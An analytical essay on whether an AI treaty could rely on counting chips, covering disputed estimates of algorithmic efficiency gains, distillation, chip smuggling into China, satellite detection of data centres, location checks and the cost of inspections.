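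Suppose training a model takes 10^26 FLOP and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. One chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a developer needs about 29,000 chips to finish in that time. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, another developer could get the same result in 100 days three years later with about 1,100 chips. If they cut it tenfold a year, 29 chips would be enough. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 such chips undeclared, and at the tenfold rate those 16 could train the model in about six months.

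These numbers are only an illustration. They assume that progress continues at a steady rate and is equally fast at every scale of training, and researchers disagree about both.

### How fast the requirement is falling

Recent estimates run from about twofold to sixtyfold a year. The data are limited because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and because most tests of AI ability become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones.

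Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the second problem by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. Most of them work at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues put k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, so the factor is about 6.

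The weak point is k. To measure it, Ho and colleagues needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way, and they had enough data for only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The compute requirement falls fourfold a year if k is estimated from the Llama 2 family and twentyfold if it is estimated from the Llama 3.1 family, and they do not know why the two results differ so much. Their full range for the yearly reduction is from a factor of 1 (no progress at all) to a factor of 50.

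Scher, the first author of the draft treaty, used a simpler method in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability on a published index, he tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across levels was sixteenfold a year, and an average using weights he chose was nearly sixtyfold. After considering other studies, he estimated twentyfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold.

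Single models can badly distort such lines. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that GPT-5 matched Grok 4's performance about a month after Grok 4's release, with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Rohin Shah, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone*, argued that Scher's results depended on two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1. Scher repeated the calculation without them and got 44 instead of nearly 60, with the median still at 16. Shah withdrew the objection but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned recent models to the tests. He agreed that the usual earlier estimate, threefold a year, was too low for what Scher was measuring.

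Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly followers can reproduce an ability somebody has already achieved. Followers know that it can be done, and they may be able to train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues wanted to measure how much the methods themselves had improved, so they tried to exclude models trained on the outputs of others. The catch-up rate is more relevant to an inspector worried about a small hidden project, since such a project would use every shortcut it could find.

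Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments instead. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, and found that the improvements they tested, combined, cut the compute needed by less than tenfold. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to Transformers, the design behind today's leading models. Its benefit grew with scale. A Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, they estimate that improvements since 2012 cut the compute needed by 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

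Their LSTM experiments stayed below about 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. They also relied on other people's estimates of the effect of better data, which the Epoch AI essay suggests may be responsible for much of the progress.

| Source | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model of test scores and training compute | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
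| MIRI | Least compute used to reach each level of ability, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold; best guess 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI (essay) | One researcher's judgement after reviewing the estimates | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on small models, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1-fold | None; sensitive to the extrapolation |

Gundlach and colleagues also show that a rate of efficiency growth measured against an old design may not apply to a current model. They imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same modern refinement. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. The example of the 29,000 chips starts from a current model, so if most past savings came from abandoning LSTMs, future savings could be much smaller.

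Limits on compute might then also slow the search for better methods, because a method that helps only at large scale shows little benefit in a small experiment.

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has nevertheless kept falling since Transformers became standard. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023 scores 126 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and its training took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores 141 and took less than a quarter as much compute to train. This is only one pair of models, and OpenAI could have used its larger models to help train gpt-oss-120b.

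### Getting the ability without the training run

All these estimates concern developers who train their own models. Many of these developers publish the weights, so others can use a model without training one. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. It had earlier put the gap at three months and about 7 points.

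The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests suggest. The lag may also rise and fall in a cycle that an average doesn't show. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, the gap opens when a leading company finds a new approach, such as training models to reason at length, and closes as others work out how to copy it.

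Whichever figure is right, the lag is short compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty. It also depends partly on companies' choices. If the developers of the best open-weight models stopped publishing them, the lag would grow even if nobody's chips changed.

Stealing a model's weights would have the same effect as publishing them. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after the company had begun sharing them with approved researchers. A government that stole weights would have good reason to keep it secret, so the public record is a poor guide to how often this happens. Counting the victim's chips would not reveal the theft either.

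A developer without the weights of somebody else's model can still ask it a very large number of questions and train a new model on the answers, which engineers loosely call distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT language model while using about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute Google used to train BERT. An inspector who saw only the distillation run would miss most of the compute behind the new model.

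The practice seems to be common. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Fast Company Middle East reports that somebody allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out how it works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models. At about four bytes a token, that is about 16 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

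Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index and took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150 and may have taken eleven times as much, though that estimate is speculative. The margins of error on the two scores overlap. If Anthropic's accusation is correct, some of Moonshot's reduction in compute came from using other companies' compute rather than from better methods.

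Distillation is limited by how much a small model can learn. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of difficult problems from an American mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, which is probably not enough to make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. Distillation also requires a more capable model to learn from, so it mainly spreads existing abilities. A company can hinder it by keeping its best model to itself.

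Developers are also moving compute away from the initial training run, in which a model learns by predicting large amounts of text. They increasingly follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher judged that for most models up to 2025 this later stage took less than a tenth as much compute as the first, though a few, such as Grok 4, used a lot. Companies publish so little about this stage that Epoch AI could not estimate a trend.

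Models trained to reason also use more compute each time they run, because they write out long chains of working before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this training improved the first such models as much as using ten times more compute in initial training would have. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba and found that the newer one outperformed its predecessor after about a tenth of the training, but was more expensive to run because its answers were much longer.

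A legal limit on the size of a training run becomes less useful as this shift continues, because a developer could stay under it and make up the difference by running the model for longer. The draft treaty has a separate limit on further training of existing models, which would cover reinforcement learning if inspectors could recognise it. Recognising it may be difficult, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model, which companies also do to serve customers.

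The shift weakens a limit on training runs more than it weakens a count of chips, because all this work needs chips. It also makes stolen weights somewhat less valuable, since a thief with few chips could run only a few copies of a model that reasons at length, though a few might be enough for some purposes.

### What the largest developers keep

Defenders of compute accounting can accept most of this and still argue that large amounts of compute will matter. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model. Large developers also benefit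 from this second effect, so they normally reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

On this view, governments can count chips to learn who is likely to develop powerful AI first, which gives them some time to prepare before others follow. Sastry and colleagues set this modest aim for controls on compute.

The current market gives the argument some support. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI doubts that better methods can close a gap of that size, because AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and a company with more chips can try more ideas. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, describes open-weight models as in "perpetual catch-up" while the best closed models move on to more valuable tasks.

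How long the leaders' head start lasts depends on how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, and that rate is disputed. Suppose a leader stops where it is, and a follower can use a tenth as much compute for a training run. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the follower needs about two years to reach the leader's present level. At tenfold it needs one year, and at sixtyfold less than seven months. Two years might be long enough to repair vulnerable software and prepare public health agencies, but seven months probably would not be.

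A head start also protects people only against dangers that a better model can counter. Pilz and colleagues think leading models might find and fix security flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but expect defence to be much harder in biotechnology. A model that can help somebody make a dangerous pathogen doesn't become safer because a better model exists elsewhere.

Limits on compute might still slow the leaders. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year on their scale. They estimate that with training compute held constant, better methods would have produced about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). On that estimate, a freeze on compute would roughly halve the speed of progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that better methods depend on scale, a freeze would slow progress further.

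The argument for counting chips would fail if AI systems took over AI research and improved their own software very quickly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* concludes that if this is possible, hardware constraints would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful in a short time. The Epoch AI essay argues that a shortage of compute would probably hold such a process back, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would make training 100,000 times more efficient within a year. The work of the 29,000 chips would then need less than one. Relying entirely on chip counts in a treaty would therefore be a serious risk, even if the Epoch essay is probably right about the shortage of compute.

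### Measurements that would narrow the dispute

The most useful figure for an inspectorate would be the smallest number of chips with which anyone can produce a specified dangerous ability. The inspectorate would have to repeat the measurement every year with the same test, and keep the test secret so that developers could not tune their models to it. Existing studies instead use scores on general tests, which may improve faster or more slowly than the abilities that governments fear.

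Scher and Shah each made a forecast that comes fairly close to such a measurement. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a September 2025 model that took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and predicted the least compute that would produce an equally capable model a year later. Scher's central figure was 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP and Shah's was about 3 × 10^23, which are twentyfold and thirteenfold reductions. They had argued at length about methods but made similar predictions. Checking the forecasts will require the same version of the test index and reliable figures for training compute, including the compute used to train any other model whose outputs the developer used.

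A group with more chips could also repeat the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues at a larger scale, starting from a current model and including data and reinforcement learning. If the compute savings at that scale came mostly from methods that work only with large amounts of compute, small hidden projects would be less worrying. But if methods that also work on a few dozen chips produced large savings, a treaty based on counting chips would be useful for only a few years.

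Researchers also need to find out how much followers depend on leaders. They could check whether open-weight models fall further behind on private tests when a leading company withholds its best model from the public. If the lag hardly changes, followers are making their own progress, and securing weights and outputs will not hold them back for long. A longer lag would suggest that much of followers' apparent efficiency comes from leaders' models, and that governments could extend the head start by protecting models as well as counting chips.

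## Whether AI chips can be counted and found

Governments would learn something from counting AI chips only if they knew how many to expect. At a nuclear plant the material balance supplies that figure, and a country's chips could have a balance of the same form:

expected stock = opening stock + chips made or imported − exports − retirements

Inspectors would compare the number of chips they expected with the number they found. No international body does this today, but researchers have estimated most of the figures needed from company accounts, customs records and satellite images. The errors in those estimates give a rough idea of the accuracy an official count would have to beat.

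### Entries in the ledger

| Entry | Who has the records | What outsiders can use |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Cloud companies and other owners | Past sales, from company accounts |
| Chips made | Chip designers, and the factories that make chips and memory for them | Revenue, prices and analysts' estimates |
| Imports and exports | Customs authorities and exporters | Trade statistics, mostly in dollars |
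| Retirements | Owners and recyclers | Very little beyond a typical lifespan |
| Chips found | Data-centre operators | Satellite images, building permits and company announcements |

A few companies hold the best records of AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so inspectors could compile most of the initial inventory from these companies' asset registers. The rest would take longer, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists the owners of a significant minority of chips only as "Other".

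Measuring a stock of chips also requires a common unit, since a new chip may be several times as fast as an old one. Researchers use the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This unit is less reliable than the gram is for plutonium, because the ratio between two chips can change with the number format and chips in use often fall short of their specifications. Inspectors would do better to count individual chips by serial number, and to convert the count to H100-equivalents only when judging how much a discrepancy matters.

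Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, based on sales up to about the previous October. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 as 2.96 million, or 65.5% of the total, which implies about 4.5 million from all the designers it covers. Adding these figures gives an estimate of roughly 20 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million in 2026, using a slightly different conversion, so the stock has probably more than doubled in a year.

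The world's AI compute is growing so fast that a treaty could start late and still cover most of it. If inspectors had begun in January 2026 and never learned about any older chips, those chips would make up less than half of the stock by December, and a shrinking share after that. Epoch AI thinks a data-centre chip typically lasts three to six years, whereas plutonium stays useful in a bomb for decades.

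Public counts of AI chips are still far too rough for an inspector. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates with ranges of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and it makes no explicit allowance for retired chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI also discovered that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Nearly all the public figures come from this one institute, so few outsiders can catch such errors.

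### How concentrated production is

Designers' sales figures are easier to check because a few suppliers make the main parts of their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes three of them. TSMC makes the logic, which does the calculations, and does the advanced packaging that joins logic to memory. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the US company Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the logic.

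The American chip designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon take 80% to 85% of TSMC's packaging capacity, and in the second half of 2025 they used nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. They used only about 11% of the most advanced logic, because phones and personal computers also need it. Inspectors would therefore learn more about AI chips by tracking memory and packaging than by tracking logic.

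Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, carries eight stacks of memory. If memory makers sold 8 million stacks for this chip and Nvidia reported making 900,000 chips, which would use 7.2 million stacks, inspectors could ask what happened to the other 800,000. Some would be in warehouses or half-finished chips, and some would have been scrapped. Epoch AI already adjusts for inventories and manufacturing delays in such comparisons, but it has to estimate the suppliers' output from their revenue and other indirect figures. Inspectors wouldn't need to estimate it if they had the suppliers' order books.

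For now, a secret chip factory is less of a worry than a secret centrifuge plant. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, reports that manufacturers cannot keep up with demand and need years to add capacity. A government building a secret chip factory would face the same delays and would probably have to order machines from suppliers that inspectors could watch.

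Chinese production is growing, but from a low base. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Because these chips are slower than Nvidia's H100, the 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Memory is the main constraint. Huawei has relied partly on stockpiled foreign memory, which Epoch AI assumes will run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

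A small share of the world total can still be a large number of chips. The 10^26 FLOP training run in the earlier example needed about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and Huawei's output for 2026 is about 30 times that. A ledger without China's factories would therefore miss enough compute for many large training runs. Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing systems as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

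### Smuggled chips as missing material

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A smuggled chip is recorded as sold somewhere else, but an inspector who checked there would not find it. Smuggling is therefore the nearest counterpart to material unaccounted for (MUF).

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

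Epoch AI's smuggling estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from criminal charges and press investigations, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling to reach about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, and comes to about 700,000. The largest unknown in the first calculation is the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI puts at 10% to 80%. A 10% rate implies a total eight times as large as an 80% rate. Averaging the two calculations gives a narrower range than either has alone, but they draw on some of the same press reports, so the true uncertainty may be wider.

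Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025) estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000, and an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. Their agreement is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for its count of sellers.

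Inspectors would look for gaps like the one reported at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. The gap does not establish where those processors are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

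Customs records allow a similar check between countries. According to Epoch AI, China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of exports to China. Nuclear inspectors compare shippers' and receivers' figures in the same way, as they did at Tokai. Mismatches in trade statistics often have innocent causes, such as different rules for goods in transit, so the gap of 3.2 billion dollars is a reason to investigate but not enough to support a conclusion.

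Subtracting the chips found from the chips sold worldwide could not have revealed the smuggling, because smuggled chips make up about 3% of the stock and the ledger's errors are larger than that. The bookkeeping mistake of April 2026 alone exceeded the central estimate of smuggled chips. Most of what is known about the smuggling comes from prosecutors and journalists, much as the IAEA learned of hidden nuclear sites from intelligence agencies and defectors. Even the low estimate of 290,000 would fill ten clusters of 29,000 chips, although many of the smuggled chips went to separate buyers in small lots.

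A treaty that China had joined might do better. Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so owners there might declare their chips if the treaty allowed them to keep them. An honest opening declaration would put much of the missing stock on record, but inspectors would still need a way to tell whether it was honest.

### What can be seen from above

Chips give off no radiation and have no isotopic signature, so inspectors could not detect a training run by wiping surfaces. Large data centres are still conspicuous, because they need substations, backup generators and rows of cooling equipment, and take a year or more to build.

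Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a current example. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that its computing equipment has 170 megawatts of power capacity and that its chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI could tell from an August 2026 satellite image that one building was running, because some of its cooling-tower fans had coloured smears over them. Satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so only turning fans produce these smears.

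The analysts estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment, then calculated how many chips of the most likely types that power could run, without seeing any of the chips. Their estimate works out to about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A building with chips twice as efficient would look the same from above but could do twice as much computation. Images can therefore show that a large site exists and roughly how much power it can use, but inspectors would have to go inside to count the chips.

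A site like Horinger is much easier to find than a centrifuge plant, and is more like the huge diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Horinger has only about 7% of the capacity of the current leader, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

In September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary commercial data centres that nobody has yet studied. Epoch AI finds sites largely through company announcements, news reports and social media, and then studies them in satellite images. This method has an important weakness for arms control, since a government would not announce a secret site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends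 satellite images as one of several methods for verifying AI agreements, which seems about right.

It is uncertain how small a cluster would have to be to escape notice, but power use gives some idea. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and servers and cooling roughly double that, so a cluster of 29,000 needs about 41 megawatts. Epoch AI describes sites ranging from under 50 megawatts to more than 1,000, which puts such a cluster near the bottom of that range. A thousand H100s need about 1.4 megawatts, no more than a large office building, so they would probably escape notice from above.

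A thousand chips are too few to train a leading model by present methods. But running at 40% of capacity, they would need only about a month to perform the 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty prohibits. Satellites could help enforce a limit aimed at the largest projects, but not one as low as the treaty's. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, more of the projects that matter will be too small for satellites to detect.

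### What a located chip is doing

An inspector who finds every chip at a declared site still does not know what the chips compute. The operator can use the same building to run a model for customers in the morning and train a new one at night.

The owner of a chip is often not its user either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI counts those chips under the companies that own them. Chinese customers can also rent chips in other countries, which US export controls generally permit. A national ledger would correctly list such chips as being in Malaysia, for example, without showing that a Chinese company was training a model on them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends that cloud companies identify their customers, as banks do, and expresses hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's compute.

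Proposed remedies differ in what they could establish and in how soon they could be ready.

| Remedy | What it could establish | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Workable in principle with existing chips; accurate to a region, not a building |
| On-chip records | Which programs a chip has run | Related security features are common, but might not withstand a hostile government |
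| Verified workload logs | Whether declared work accounts for a chip's activity | Mostly research; many of the devices do not exist yet |
| Inspections | Whether registered chips are present and intact | Adaptable from nuclear practice |

In a location check, a computer in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a digitally signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The check might show that a chip sold to Singapore is no longer in the region, but not whether it is in the right building.

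American legislators have focused mostly on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled chips within six months of becoming law and oblige exporters to report diverted chips. US export policy has also aimed to protect domestic supply. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, exporters seeking a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 to China must show that the sales will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers. This condition does not help establish where the chips end up.

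Industry practice relies heavily on the seller and on voluntary measures. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing location software that customers could choose to install. It also visits some large installations, but a single visit by the seller does not provide continuity of knowledge. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases includes a 120-million-dollar order that was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff.

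China has reason to distrust checks that an American company controls. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A treaty would need equipment that both sides had examined.

Logs of what chips have done are further off. Baker and colleagues list the remaining engineering problems. For on-chip records, engineers still need a reliable way to check that a finished chip matches its published design. For external devices, they need to manufacture suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, and find tests that expose code written to fake a declared training run.

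### What inspections might cost

In 2023 Baker made an early estimate of the cost of inspections, assuming that every advanced AI chip had a unique identifier and an entry in an international register. Inspectors would choose identifiers at random, ask to see those chips and check that nobody had tampered with them. The number of chips they must examine each year is:

n = F × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

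Here N is the number of chips on the register, M is the number that would have to be missing for a serious violation, p is the desired chance of finding at least one of the missing chips, and F is how many times a year inspectors repeat the check. Baker assumed a register of 2.5 billion chips, far more than exist, and a violation involving 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would need to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in its physical inventories and checks another 25,000 seals.

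Baker also compared the IAEA's roughly 2,900 inspections a year with the number of large data centres, estimated at between 100 and 1,000. Interrupting work for chip inspections might cost 0.006% of the world's economic output, against 0.002% for nuclear inspections, even on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that AI chips produced all of that output. Baker called these calculations extremely rough.

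With numbers closer to the present, sampling seems to require relatively few checks. If the register held 20 million chips and a violation involved 29,000 of them, inspectors would need to examine about 1,600 for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. A training run might last only 100 days, so they would have to repeat this nearly four times a year, for a total of about 5,800 checks. If only 1,000 chips were missing, inspectors would need about 46,000 checks each time for the same chance of detection.

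Checking random samples can reveal that a registered chip is missing, but it cannot find chips that were never registered, just as IAEA inspectors could not find undeclared uranium in Iraq by counting reactor fuel. Baker would therefore also monitor chip factories and their suppliers. Baker assumed that this monitoring would not interrupt production. If it did, the costs could be much higher, especially while manufacturers are struggling to meet demand. The estimate also excludes the cost of developing secure monitoring devices and fitting them to chips.

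### A pilot

Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot programmes, perhaps beginning with voluntary commitments by companies, and having outside experts try to defeat the equipment. A useful pilot could follow one type of chip for a year. A memory maker, a packaging plant, a designer and two cloud companies would each report their figures separately to a small inspection team, which would reconcile them every three months and visit data centres to check a random sample of serial numbers.

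The organisers should also remove some chips from the companies' declarations without telling the inspectors. This would show how large a discrepancy the inspectors could detect, and how often they raised a false alarm over a late delivery or a broken server. The participants should agree beforehand on what would count as failure. If the pilot covered 5 million chips, an unexplained difference of 1% would be 50,000 chips. That is more than enough for the training run in the example, so the companies' records would have to agree much more closely. If cooperative companies could not manage this, rival governments probably could not either.

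The cloud companies could run a similar test for workloads by declaring a mixture of real and false training runs on a few thousand chips and asking the inspectors to pick out the false ones. A separate team could search a region for data centres using only satellite images and electricity records. Comparing the team's list with the operators' records would show how small a site the team could reliably find.
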